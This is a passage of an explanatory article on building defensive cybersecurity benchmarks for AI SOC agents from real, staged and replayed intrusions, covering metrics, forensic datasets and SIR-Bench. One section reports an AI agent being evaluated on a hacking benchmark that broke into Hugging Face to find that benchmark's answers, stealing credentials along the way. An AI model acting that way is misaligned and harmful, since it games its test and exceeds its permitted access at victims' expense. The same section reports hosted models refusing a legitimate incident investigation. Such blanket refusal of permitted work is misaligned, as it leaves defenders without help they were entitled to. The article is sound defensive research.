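# Building defensive cybersecurity evaluations for AI agents from reconstructed real-world intrusions

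## What security operations involve and what a defensive evaluation tests

A defensive cybersecurity evaluation measures how well a person, a tool or an AI system can notice, investigate and stop an attack on computer systems. Some of these evaluations are based on real break-ins. Their builders either release the records an intrusion left behind or repeat its steps in a laboratory to produce new ones. The AI benchmarks SIR-Bench and SecRespond use the laboratory method. The test-taker then has to work out what happened. Researchers in digital forensics and intrusion detection have made such test data for more than twenty-five years, but the test-taker is now often an AI agent.

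Such a test imitates the work of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to intrusions. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists triage, analysis and response among a SOC's main functions, along with threat intelligence and hunting for intruders that alerts have missed.

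### One alert, from triage to repair

Suppose the SOC of an accountancy firm receives an alert that a document reader on a payroll clerk's laptop has just started a scripting program. Computers, networks and cloud services produce logs and other records as they run, called telemetry. The laptop sends its telemetry to a central searchable store, the security information and event management system (SIEM). The alert was triggered when a detection rule in the SIEM matched a suspicious pattern.

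So far this is only an event. In its current guidance, the US standards institute NIST uses "event" for anything observable that involves computing assets, even a login or a software update (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*). It defines an incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or that violates or threatens to violate security policy.

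In alert triage, a first-tier analyst decides whether an alert reflects a real attack, then either closes it or escalates it to more senior colleagues. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that large security operations centers (SOCs) handle tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed compromises. Often the detection rule has worked as intended but the activity is legitimate, for example because the IT department runs a script that behaves like an attacker's. The analyst can ask the IT department whether it runs such a script, and escalate the alert if it doesn't. Escalating a harmless alert wastes an analyst's time, but closing a real one can leave an attack undetected, because a closed alert may never be reviewed again.

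The investigation then draws on several logs. The mail log shows that the clerk received an attachment from an unfamiliar address at 9.31. Process records on the laptop show the script contacting an outside server. Sign-in logs show the clerk's account opening a session at 10.05 on a file server she had never used, and the file server's own log shows a folder of payroll records leaving at 10.20. No single log records the whole sequence, and most entries in each are unrelated to it.

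The investigators reconstruct the attack from these pieces. Nelson and colleagues recommend establishing the sequence of events, the machines involved in each, and the root cause. They also recommend looking for traces on machines nobody has yet suspected, since a superficial search can leave an intruder active elsewhere. In our case, the investigators find the same attachment on a second laptop, where no rule fired.

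The investigators will probably describe what they found using ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attacker behaviour, which MITRE (2026) says is based on real-world observations. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting in, moving to another machine or taking data out. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and the clerk's attachment falls under the technique called phishing. The version for company systems had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Benchmark builders use these entries to describe what their datasets cover. The entries are fairly coarse labels, so two intrusions that share a technique can leave quite different records.

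The next step is containment, which keeps the incident from growing. The SOC cuts both laptops off from the network and suspends the clerk's account. Responders sometimes delay containment to watch the intruder and learn more, but the intruder may get further in while they wait. Eradication then removes the malicious program and closes the way in. Recovery restores machines from clean backups and changes passwords, which often takes weeks or months after a large incident.

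### AI agents in the SOC

An AI agent here is a language model that can query logs and run tools over many steps. The model writes a query, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and decides what to do next. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent investigating a suspected port scan, in which somebody probes a machine to see which services it offers. The agent opens a command shell, runs a traffic-analysis program on a file of captured network data, and gets a list of repeated connection attempts from one address to many ports on another. It condenses that output to the details that matter for security, adds them to its notes, and repeats this cycle until it answers the question, gives up or reaches the limit on cycles.

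Companies already sell such agents. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, Google's agent runs and refines searches, rebuilds the chain of programs behind an alert and returns a verdict with an explanation, within 60 seconds on average. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) reports that the agent had investigated over 5 million alerts by June 2026. This is Google's own figure, and it doesn't show how many of those alerts the agent judged correctly. Microsoft made four defensive agents generally available in November 2026, according to *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026). In this year's survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined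 workflow, according to a sponsor's summary, Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026).

### The parts of a test

Any test of such an agent needs evidence to examine, a task, a ground truth (the record of what actually happened) and a rule for scoring answers against it. ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, is a fairly simple example. Its evidence is four days of recorded telemetry containing a multi-stage attack, which the researchers fed through a working SIEM to trigger detection rules. The agent takes one alert, decides how far to search the surrounding records, and then escalates or dismisses the alert. The researchers established the ground truth by matching each alert to existing annotations of the attack, and they hid the resulting labels from the agent. The scoring rule compares the agent's decision with the label.

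Other tasks require more than a yes-or-no answer. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditBench, which has a triage task and three others: find how an intruder arranged to keep access to a machine (persistence), where the intruder moved to another machine (lateral movement), and what data the intruder took out (exfiltration). The model must give specific details, such as the name of the stolen file and the time it left, and a program checks them against the ground truth.

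That works for file names and times but not for a written account of an incident, because two correct accounts may have hardly a sentence in common. Benchmark builders often score such accounts with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's written answer against a list of criteria, such as "identifies the attachment as the way in". A judge is much cheaper than a panel of analysts, but it can misgrade, and any error makes the score wrong, so somebody has to check its grades against human grades.

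Many security benchmarks are quizzes or capture-the-flag puzzles, neither of which involves an investigation. Quizzes ask what a term means or which procedure applies. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the player solves a prepared challenge to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. The player has a single goal and knows the work is done once the flag is found. Investigators have several questions to answer at once (who, where, how) and no such signal that they have finished. In triage, the right answer is usually that nothing bad happened.

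One of AuditBench's results shows that knowing the material is not enough for this kind of work. Anand and colleagues put ATT&CK's descriptions of lateral movement, with examples, in the prompt, so that no model had to remember what the term meant. They gave five models logs from OpTC, a large public dataset from the US defence research agency DARPA. The best model found 7 of the 19 instances of lateral movement. A quiz would not have revealed this weakness, though these were 2025 models and newer ones may well do better.

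### True and false positives, recall and precision

SOC staff call an alert a true positive if it reflects a real attack and a false positive if the activity behind it was harmless. Benchmark builders apply the same words to the agent's decisions, which can be confusing. In their usage a true positive is an attack alert that the agent escalated, a false positive is a harmless alert that it escalated, and a false negative is an attack alert that it closed. Take 100 alerts, again invented, of which 10 come from an attack:

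| | From an attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | 8 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) | 12 |
| Agent closes | 2 (false negatives) | 86 (true negatives) | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall is the share of attack alerts that the agent escalated, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that really came from an attack, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum (0.73 here) and is high only if both are high. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 94%, only four points above the 90% that an agent would get by closing all 100 alerts unread.

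Precision also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose the same agent, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, faces 10,000 alerts, of which 10 come from an attack. It still catches 8, but it also escalates about 444 harmless alerts, so its precision falls below 2%. A test in which attacks are more common than in normal operations can therefore make an agent look far more usable than it would be in practice.

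Real agents both escalate harmless alerts and close alerts about real attacks. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on 225 attack alerts and 1,022 harmless ones. The best had a recall of 59.6% and an F1 score of 0.744, which implies a precision of about 99%. Almost every alert it escalated was a real attack, but it closed about two in five attack alerts. The researchers' own design, AIDA, in which separate agents propose, challenge and judge each verdict, raised recall to 96.9% with the same model.

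Gemini 2.5 Pro, another 2025 model, erred the other way in AuditBench's triage task. On the OpTC data, it caught all 5 attacks but also flagged 116 of 145 harmless chunks of log. Its F1 score was 0.08, partly because the scoring rule counts a detected attack only once, however many of its chunks the model flags, but counts every flagged harmless chunk as a separate false positive.

### Ground truth, sanitization, realism and reuse

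All these figures presuppose a sound test, and there are at least four places where an incident-derived test can be unsound.

The ground truth may be wrong. OpTC came with an official timeline of its attacks, but when Anand and colleagues looked up the listed times in the logs, the activity had often happened some seconds earlier or later. A scoring program that compares timestamps could mark a correct answer wrong because of that gap, even though it would hardly matter to a person reading the timeline. Three researchers matched the timeline to the logs by hand, using process names, addresses and other identifiers.

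Sanitization, the removal or replacement of information that identifies people, organisations or secrets, may destroy evidence. Real incident records need it because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, they can contain details of exploited vulnerabilities and the names of users who may have done something inappropriate. Jajodia and colleagues replaced names in their written scenario descriptions with phrases like "an employee", which does no harm in a description. But replacing every account name in the accountancy firm's logs this way would hide the evidence that revealed the intruder, which was that the 10.05 server sign-in used the payroll clerk's account.

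Realism also matters, especially in the harmless activity that surrounds the attack. In ALERT-BENCH, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules about failed web requests, and neither rule fired on harmless activity in the test sample. By the published counts, someone who knew this could escalate every alert from those two rules, close the rest without opening a log, and achieve a recall of 97.8% and a precision of 100%, which is better than AIDA. Nothing suggests that the agents used this shortcut, and they did not have the labels that would have revealed it. But a company's web server normally produces failed requests for many innocent reasons, so an agent that did well on ALERT-BENCH by treating them as suspicious would raise false alarms in a real company.

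Reusing published cases risks contamination, meaning that a model trained on a write-up of a case could answer from memory without investigating. Jajodia and colleagues took the investigation scenarios for their benchmark, SIABench, from free training platforms for security analysts, and write-ups with the solutions are public. To reduce the risk, they reworded the descriptions, gave files neutral names (steal.pcap became capture.pcap) and ran a separate trial on cases published after the models' training had ended. The separate trial is the more convincing precaution, because renaming a file doesn't change the addresses inside it.

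## Choosing the source: real records, staged scenarios or public reports

Anyone building a test from an intrusion must first decide where the evidence will come from. Suppose the accountancy firm that lost its payroll records wants others to learn from its case. It could share the actual logs and copies of the two laptops' disks. It could pay people to act out a similar theft on spare computers and release the records from those machines. Or it could publish a written account and let others create evidence to match.

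Real records contain whatever the intruder and the staff did, including things no scriptwriter would have thought of. They also contain private data such as salaries and passwords, and nobody may ever know everything the intruder did. With a staged intrusion, the builder knows what happened because it wrote the script, and it can try to keep private data out from the start, but the evidence may be tidier than in a real case. Outsiders can often get only a written report, which contains no telemetry. A builder who starts from one has to replay the attack in a laboratory, as SIR-Bench and SecRespond do, or make up the records.

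### Criteria for a good source

Researchers in digital forensics have written about this choice since long before anyone tested AI agents. Garfinkel, Farrell and colleagues (2009), in *Bringing science to digital forensics with standardized forensic corpora*, argued that a lack of standardized shared datasets, or corpora, had held their field back. Their criteria for judging a dataset are ground truth, verisimilitude, release restrictions and scale, as McCarrin, Green and Gera (2018) list them in *Creating and understanding email communication networks to aid digital forensic investigations*. Two years after the Garfinkel paper, Woods, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Creating Realistic Corpora for Security and Forensic Education*, set four objectives for datasets meant for teaching. The two lists largely match:

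| What a builder needs to know | Garfinkel and colleagues | Woods and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone know the right answer? | Ground truth | Answer keys |
| Does the evidence resemble a real case? | Verisimilitude | Realistic wear and depth; realistic background data |
| Who may have a copy? | Release restrictions | Sharing and redistribution |
| Is there enough of it? | Scale | (not listed) |

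Woods and colleagues say an answer key should explain what information each piece of evidence contains, where it is and how a student should find it. "Wear" means the traces that ordinary use leaves on a computer, such as old emails, installed programs and browsing history. Background data is the large amount of irrelevant material that an investigator has to search through, and most earlier teaching datasets had little of it.

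Data have verisimilitude when they resemble what examiners meet in their work closely enough for results to carry over. McCarrin and colleagues connect this to Garfinkel and colleagues' distinction between real and realistic data. Real data come from people who were using their computers for their own purposes. *Methods for Creating Realistic Disk Images for Forensics Tool Testing and Education* (Peitso and Garfinkel, 2009) describes realistic data as data that may be artificial but are representative of what an investigator would find in the field. A builder who calls data realistic therefore has to support that claim with some kind of comparison. Real data don't need this support, although one company's records may still be unlike another's.

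Satisfying all the criteria at once is hard. Yannikos, Graner and colleagues (2014) observe in *Data Corpora for Digital Forensics Education and Research* that real corpora typically lack the ground truth a proper evaluation needs, while synthetic ones are useful only if the method of making them guarantees realistic properties. McCarrin and colleagues wanted to test a way of mapping a person's contacts from the email addresses on a hard drive, but found no existing dataset that met their needs on all four criteria. They instead copied ten drives from seven volunteers and interviewed the owners to check the results. This gave them real data with good ground truth, but the sample was small, and their agreement with the volunteers forbade releasing any of the drives.

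They first developed the method on a staged dataset, M57-Patents, and doubted that it would work as well on real drives, but it did. This is some evidence that staged data can be good enough, though the task was fairly narrow. Grouping addresses depends much less on how an intruder behaves than investigating an incident does.

### A real intrusion: the Forensic Challenge of 2001

The Honeynet Project, a group of security professionals, ran honeypots, which are computers set up to be attacked so that researchers can watch the intruders. On 7 November 2000 somebody broke into one, a Linux server with a default installation. In January 2001 the Project released copies of the server's disk and invited anyone to work out what had happened.

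In *Honeynet Project Forensic Challenge*, Dittrich says that entrants received copies of the six disk partitions, a few alerts from the Project's intrusion detection system and some basic facts about the machine. The organisers had changed only the machine's name. They asked entrants for the method and time of the break-in, every file the intruder had added or changed, a timeline with supporting evidence, a summary for managers and an estimate of the cost.

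Hardly any victim of a break-in could have released so much. Dave Dittrich, who organised the challenge, had analysed other hacked systems in detail but had never been able to disclose their full contents because of privacy and confidentiality concerns. The honeypot raised no such concerns, as he explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Forensic Challenge*. The Project also copied the disk while the server was still running, so that the intruder could return and surveillance could continue. Because the original disk kept changing, nobody could later compare the copies with it exactly. Dittrich advised investigators to consider a different procedure if they might need the evidence in court.

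The organisers based the answer on keystrokes they had captured from the intruder and on Dittrich's own analysis of the disk, done with help from Wietse Venema, co-author of a forensic toolkit. They planned to publish both only with the results. When entrants asked whether the organisers or the intruder had left a particular trace, Dittrich refused to say, since working that out was part of the challenge.

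The Honeynet Project's Forensic Challenge received thirteen entries, twelve of which reported the time spent. *Results of The Forensic Challenge* gives an average of 48 hours for those twelve investigations, with a range from 10 to 104. The intruder had taken about half an hour. Most entrants ran out of time before they thought they were done. Nearly every entrant found something the others had missed, and Dittrich said that he too had both found and missed things.

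That last result shows a risk of using an expert's report as ground truth. If the judges had treated Dittrich's analysis as complete, they could not have justified crediting a correct finding that he had overlooked. The keystrokes recorded the intruder's commands more directly, but a list of commands doesn't by itself show every file they changed. In the end, a panel of judges read each entry, scored it out of 45 points and averaged their scores.

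The Project published the entries together so readers could compare different approaches to the same disk. Its members used the material in talks and courses, and worked with the US Department of Justice and a local prosecutor's office to make such analyses usable by law enforcement. Because nobody was going to be prosecuted, investigators could discuss a real intrusion openly.

The challenge has two weaknesses as a model for today's benchmarks. No office staff worked on the honeypot, so its disk had little of the harmless activity that makes an investigation in a company difficult. Honeypots also rarely catch anything so instructive. *EviPlant* (Scanlon, Du and Lillis, 2017) reports that most attacks on them are automated, and that solutions to good examples often end up online because such examples are scarce. Woods and colleagues add that challenges like the Honeynet Project's were often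 too difficult for students, though that may matter less when testing an AI agent.

### A staged case: M57-Patents

In their March 2009 report, Peitso and Garfinkel considered hiring people to play computer users for months or years while logging every file they saved. They judged this too slow and expensive, and proposed automating most of the work. That November, their institution, the Naval Postgraduate School in California, began a much shorter version with human actors.

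M57-Patents is about a fictional patent-search company with four employees: a chief executive, an IT administrator and two researchers. The chief executive doesn't know that some of the staff are stealing equipment, selling confidential information, committing extortion or collecting illegal pictures. A man buys a used computer through a classified advertisement, finds some of the pictures and goes to the police, who trace the machine to the company and copy all its devices. The team used 43 photographs and four videos of cats, which it made itself, as the illegal material so that students could practise searching for contraband without seeing any.

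Each employee was played by one researcher, over 17 days between 16 November and 11 December 2009. Every morning the researchers received numbered cards listing their tasks, such as sending an email or visiting a website, and when to do them. They wrote down when they finished each task, and the team combined these notes into a timeline. Between the scripted tasks they did ordinary office work, and a program added more web browsing that matched each character's habits. The team recorded network traffic throughout and copied every computer's disk and memory at the end of each working day.

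The team's daily notes make the ground truth reliable. People forgot tasks and equipment broke down, so the plan alone would have been wrong in places. The team logged these deviations and never inserted evidence afterwards to make the data fit the plan. Woods and colleagues call this record-keeping a "seemingly simple but deeply important lesson", because it makes the answer key less likely to differ from the data.

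Some real information still got into the staged data. At least one researcher logged in to his personal email during the scenario, and the mail server stamped messages with the school's internet domain. The team searched the finished data for the researchers' usernames and addresses, cut the affected connections out of the network recordings, and found no trace of them on the disks. It also disabled the Microsoft programs on the public copies for copyright reasons. The copied computers therefore can't be started, but this has little effect on most forensic work.

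Anyone can download the full set of over 400 gigabytes, or a selection of just over 40 gigabytes that contains only what the police would have collected. The answer key is public only in encrypted form, and the team gives the password to people who can show that they teach forensics. Woods and colleagues admit that a determined student could still get it.

M57-Patents was built mainly for teaching, but also for testing tools and for research. McCarrin and colleagues, who used it for research, praise its well-documented ground truth but say that, despite the effort to make it realistic, it lacks the complexity of disks from people outside universities. Critics said much the same of the 1998 and 1999 DARPA intrusion detection data, which came from a simulated network. The subject of M57-Patents also makes it less suitable for testing SOC agents. The culprits are mostly employees and the investigation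 starts with a call from the police, so an agent could do well without triaging a single alert.

### Small reference sets: NIST's CFReDS

NIST maintains the Computer Forensic Reference Data Sets (CFReDS), a collection of simulated evidence. NIST made some of the sets, often for its project on testing forensic tools, and other organisations contributed the rest, according to Forensic Focus' *Challenges and Images*.

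Most of the sets are much narrower than the Honeynet or M57 data. When Yannikos and colleagues described the collection in 2014, it had one hacking case, four disk images for analysing file systems, two for text searches, two for checking tools that copy disks, and one each for a mobile device and a computer's memory. A text-search image lets a developer check whether a tool finds words stored in different character encodings. The person who made the image knows the answer because they put the words there. Experts have little room to disagree because there is no sequence of events to reconstruct.

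The hacking case comes closer to an incident investigation. Scanlon and colleagues note that NIST generated it artificially, and researchers have used it to evaluate their methods. They had few alternatives. One team that Scanlon and colleagues cite used this case and a software company's training case, and had to sign non-disclosure agreements to get two more.

Small sets like these are good for testing whether a tool works, but they are little help in predicting how it would cope with a real device. In *Revisiting the dataset gap problem*, Gonçalves, Dolos and colleagues (2022) searched for public datasets from mobile phones and found 31, 11 of them from CFReDS. They compared the contents with what they would expect on a phone in daily use, and rated each set as rich, neutral or poor in quantity and in quality. All 11 CFReDS phones were poor in quantity and none was rich in quality. Only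 about a quarter of the 31 sets had enough traces to count as realistic. This is a fair criticism of the sets as practice cases, but less so when they are used to check whether a tool can read a phone's memory chip at all.

A dataset's documentation matters at least as much as its size. According to dataset development guidance on NIST's website (NIST, 2022), the quality of a test dataset generally depends on the records its makers kept while developing it.

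### How often researchers use real data, and share it

These three collections are well known partly because so few researchers release their data. *Availability of datasets for digital forensics* (Grajeda, Breitinger and Baggili, 2017) examined 715 articles from 2010 to 2015 in five security and digital forensics venues and found that 351 used a dataset. Of those, 129 (36.7%) used real-world data and 198 (56.4%) used data that researchers had produced in an experiment, for example by acting out a scenario. Another 16 used computer-generated data, and 8 used a mixture.

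Researchers used an existing dataset in 191 of the 351 surveyed articles and made their own in the other 160. They released their data in only 6 of those 160 (3.8%), so nobody outside the original teams could rerun most of those experiments on the same data. The surveyors checked the articles by hand and left out many venues, so the exact shares could be somewhat different elsewhere, but a modest error wouldn't change the conclusion.

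The 36.7% also overstates how much evidence of real attacks was in use. "Real world" in this survey includes the emails of the failed energy company Enron, which were among the most popular datasets, and the mail archives of the Apache software project. The Real Data Corpus, a large collection of drives that researchers bought second-hand, is also real data, but Scanlon and colleagues point out that such drives don't provide material on real crimes for training. Grajeda and colleagues counted at least eight collaborations with law enforcement and name copyright and privacy law as major obstacles to sharing. There are exceptions, such as Microsoft's GUIDE dataset of real security incidents, but a builder who wants records of a real attack on a real company will usually not get them.

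### A public account without the logs: Hugging Face in July 2026

An intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows that a victim can publish a lot about an attack without releasing any evidence to analyse. The intruder was an AI agent running on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been evaluating the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and they looked for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The agent got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters.

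The attacker in the Hugging Face intrusion was active from 9 to 13 July and took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). No analyst could read through that many quickly, so Hugging Face had AI agents go through the full log, rebuild the timeline, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

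Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models over the internet. The analysis required sending them many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own computers, so the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company.

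Benchmark builders could run into the same problem. If a test contains genuine attack commands, a hosted model may fail because it refuses to read the evidence, and a low score would then be a poor measure of its ability to investigate. Milder synthetic evidence might never provoke a refusal, so the test might overstate how well the same model would perform in a real emergency.

Hugging Face has published two accounts of the incident. The disclosure of 16 July is short and doesn't name the attacker. The technical timeline of 27 July ran to 23 pages in Forlini's printed copy. OpenAI contributed to the timeline and has also published its own statements. The logs do not appear to be public. The disclosure includes none, Forlini mentions no release, and the makers of a training exercise about the incident say they had no access to them. Hugging Face hasn't said that it withheld the logs for security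 reasons. It has revoked the affected credentials, but the logs presumably still show the intruder's route through internal systems, so they would probably need to be sanitized before release.

A builder can still learn a lot from the timeline, including the order of events and the kinds of systems involved. But a public account can change after publication. Hugging Face updated its timeline within days to clarify that the infrastructure of another company, Modal, had not been compromised; the agent had used an unsecured program that a Modal customer was running there. An answer key built from an earlier version might have listed Modal as a victim. The account is also limited to what Hugging Face could see. OpenAI later reported that its models had broken into four accounts on four outside services, which Hugging Face could hardly have established from its own logs.

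OpenAI probably has the best evidence for checking the answer. It ran the agent on its own infrastructure, so it may have a record of the agent's actions, independent of the traces at Hugging Face, much as the Honeynet Project had its intruder's keystrokes. In late July it said it would publish more after an internal review.

### An exercise built from the public account

The training platform TryHackMe has turned the incident into an exercise for human analysts, *The Agent That Went Rogue*. Analysts receive six sources of evidence, including a record of the agent's actions and logs from the affected systems, and have to find, for example, when the agent first ran code inside the company. According to the introduction, the techniques are real and publicly disclosed, but a program generated the evidence to illustrate them, so analysts should treat every specific value as invented unless told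 otherwise.

Evidence generated by a program to follow the course of a real attack contains no real credentials or customer data. The makers know the right answers because their program put them there. The times and values are invented, so an analyst can't look them up in press reports about the real attack, although the general course of events is the same.

The exercise mainly lacks the volume and mess of the real intrusion. It uses 279 events to represent about 17,600, or one for every 63. At Hugging Face, much of the difficulty was finding the few attempts that had worked among thousands that had not, whereas a patient person could read 279 events one by one. TryHackMe also points out that the exercise's timestamps line up and that all the evidence is in one folder. In a real company, clocks disagree and systems keep their logs in different places for different lengths of time, so investigators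 would have to start by putting the records in order.

These simplifications are sensible for a 45-minute lesson, but they would matter much more in a benchmark, because nobody could tell from an agent's score on the 279 events whether it could have handled the original log. Testing that would require running the agent on the real records, inside Hugging Face if the company can't release them, or on a reconstruction of similar size and disorder.

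## Rebuilding incidents in a test environment: SIR-Bench and SecRespond

SIR-Bench comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and SecRespond from Alibaba. Both teams set up their own computers, attacked them and gave AI agents the traces to investigate, so no customer's logs had to leave either company. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses software to write the logs of 56 attacks, modelled on public reports, without running any attack. When an attack actually runs, the system's own logging records it, along with side effects that nobody scripted.

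### SIR-Bench: from incident record to test case

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) built *SIR-Bench* from AWS's internal records of past incident responses. They removed everything that identified a customer and reduced the records to 129 patterns. Each pattern describes the order of the attacker's actions, the layout of the cloud account and the kind of telemetry involved, but contains none of the original customer data.

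A replay framework called Once Upon A Threat turns each pattern back into an incident. It builds a cloud account like the original, with servers, file storage and user permissions. Then it carries out the attack from a machine in a separate account, so that the activity comes from outside, as a real intruder's would. In a case about stolen credentials, for example, the program might use a leaked access key, take on a role in another account, list the stored files and copy some out. The steps keep their original order, but with less time between them than in the real incident. CloudTrail, AWS's service for logging requests to a cloud account, records them as it would for any customer.

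The framework matches each of its actions to the log entries that the action caused, which gives a first draft of the answer key. Security engineers then add conclusions that take some inference. For example, if somebody creates a new user and then an access key for that user, the intruder has probably arranged a way back in. The engineers also delete findings that nobody could reasonably be expected to reach from the available logs.

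The team had a language model write variations on 129 patterns to produce 794 cases. The variations change names, regions and times, and some replace a technique with another that serves the same purpose. Engineers reviewed every variation and rejected about 15% because the sequence of events was unrealistic or left too little evidence. The benchmark has about six cases per pattern, so it is less varied than 794 unrelated cases would be.

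### False alarms that became attacks

Of the 794 cases, 475 are attacks and 319 are false alarms. Some of AWS's source records described false alarms. For each of these, Begimher and colleagues rebuilt the environment, ran real attack actions in it and used the result as an attack case instead of replaying the false alarm as a harmless one. They don't report how many of the 129 patterns they converted this way.

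The framework generates the harmless cases in a separate process. They contain innocent activity that looks suspicious, such as an administrator's routine work, storage that a company has deliberately made public, or a business partner's access from another account. Each case also contains clear evidence that the activity was harmless.

The conversion has some merit because it puts attacks into surroundings copied from real accounts, but those attacks never happened to the customers whose accounts the team copied. The generated false alarms are probably tidier than real ones. At a real company, an analyst may have to ask IT about a suspicious script, as at the accountancy firm. SIR-Bench has no such cases if every false alarm contains its own explanation.

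The proportion of attacks is also high. Begimher and colleagues say that the 40% share of false alarms is close to that in production systems, but Tsegai and colleagues report that only a negligible fraction of alerts in large SOCs are confirmed compromises. Both could be right if AWS's responders receive only alerts that have already been filtered, but the results would then apply only to the work done after that filtering.

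### Who labelled the cases, and how far they agreed

Five security engineers with three to eight years of incident response experience labelled the cases. One engineer labelled each case and a second reviewed it. They disagreed on about 8% of cases and settled those by discussion.

The engineers agreed on the triage decision 94.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.87, where 1 means perfect agreement. The two figures are consistent. With 60% attacks and 40% false alarms, two people guessing in those proportions would agree 52% of the time, so 94.2% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.88. Any disagreement is a little surprising, because the team knew from its own scripts whether it had run an attack. Perhaps the evidence in some cases did not make the answer obvious.

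The two engineers' lists of novel findings had an average Jaccard similarity of 81.3%. Jaccard similarity is the number of findings on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so on average nearly one in five findings appeared on only one list.

Begimher and colleagues also ran a calibration study, in which analysts read the agent's reports and marked which findings from the answer key each report contained. They report 94.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.87, the same figures they give for the other task. Two different tasks are unlikely to produce identical figures, so the team may have reported one result twice. If so, nobody outside AWS knows how well the analysts agreed in the calibration study, which supplied the human standard for the automatic scoring.

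### Three metrics

The first metric is triage accuracy. It has two parts: recall, or detection, and rejection, the share of false alarms that the agent dismisses.

The second and more original metric, investigation depth, counts the novel findings an agent reports. A finding is novel if it was not in the alert, is independent evidence for or against an attack, and took a search to discover. Coverage is the share of the novel findings in the answer key that the agent reports. Begimher and colleagues count novel findings because an agent could do well at triage by learning that a certain kind of alert usually means an attack, or could write a convincing report by rewording the alert, which they call "alert parroting".

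A program decides whether a sentence in the report matches a finding in the key. It uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and accepts a match if the score exceeds 0.42. The team had tried a language model for this, but human annotators often disagreed with its decisions. The team tested several thresholds and chose 0.42 because it agreed best with human labels, at 91.3%. Agreement on new reports could be somewhat lower because the threshold was chosen using those same labels.

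Matching by shared words can credit a false finding and miss a correct one. Suppose the key contains "The attacker copied the payroll folder to an outside address". A report stating that the attacker did *not* copy the payroll folder to an outside address would share nine words with it in order and score about 0.8, which counts as a match. "Salary files left the company for an unknown server" is correct but would score about 0.2 and get no credit. The measures of depth also don't penalise false findings, so reporting more findings can raise an agent's score but not lower it.

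SIR-Bench does use an LLM judge to check whether the evidence supports the triage decision. The judge assumes that no attack took place unless concrete evidence shows otherwise.

The third metric is the share of expected tools that the agent used. AWS's agent used all of them in every investigation, so the team made this metric optional and recommends it mainly for weaker models.

### The results, and a check of the tables

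Begimher and colleagues ran their agent ten times over two weeks. On average it detected 97.1% of attacks, missing 14 of 475, and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. But in the attack cases it reported only 41.9% of the novel findings that a thorough investigation should have produced.

The paper also breaks the results down by type of attack. The last row below shows the overall results recalculated from those categories, weighted by the number of cases in each. The three columns on the right give the share of attack cases in which the agent reported at least three, five or seven novel findings.

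| | Attacks detected | False alarms rejected | Novel findings covered | 3 or more | 5 or more | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.3% | 61.0% | 35.7% | 75.6% | 42.2% | 23.0% |
| Unauthorized access | 97.3% | 76.8% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 61.2% | 47.9% |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% | 25.2% | 54.9% | 37.8% | 27.0% |
| Malicious file execution | 96.3% | 47.8% | 18.0% | 42.6% | 7.4% | 1.9% |
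| Published overall | 97.1% | 73.4% | 41.9% | 64.6% | 68.4% | 47.4% |
| Recalculated overall | 97.1% | 68.7% | 33.9% | 67.3% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

Only the detection rate survives the check. The category rates imply 461 detected attacks out of 475, exactly as published.

For false alarms, the categories add up to about 219 rejections out of 319 (68.7%), but the published total is 234 (73.4%). The difference matters because Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with experienced analysts, who they say reject 70 to 80% of false alarms. The agent falls within that range only if the published total is right; the category sum puts it just below. The comparison is rough either way, because the analysts' figures come from AWS's operational data rather than from people working on these cases.

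The figures for depth cannot all be right. The paper reports five or more novel findings in 68.4% of cases but three or more in only 64.6%, even though every case with five or more also has three or more. The 68.4% is also higher than the figure for any of the four categories, which is impossible for an average of them. Overall coverage is 41.9%, the same as in the best category, even though the other three are well below it. Somebody may have copied that number into the wrong row. If the category figures are right, the agent covered about a third of the novel findings.

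The paper's combined triage score has a different problem. Begimher and colleagues wanted missed attacks to count far more than false alarms, so they used an F-score that gives detection nine times the weight of rejection. With D for the detection rate and R for the rejection rate, the formula they print is:

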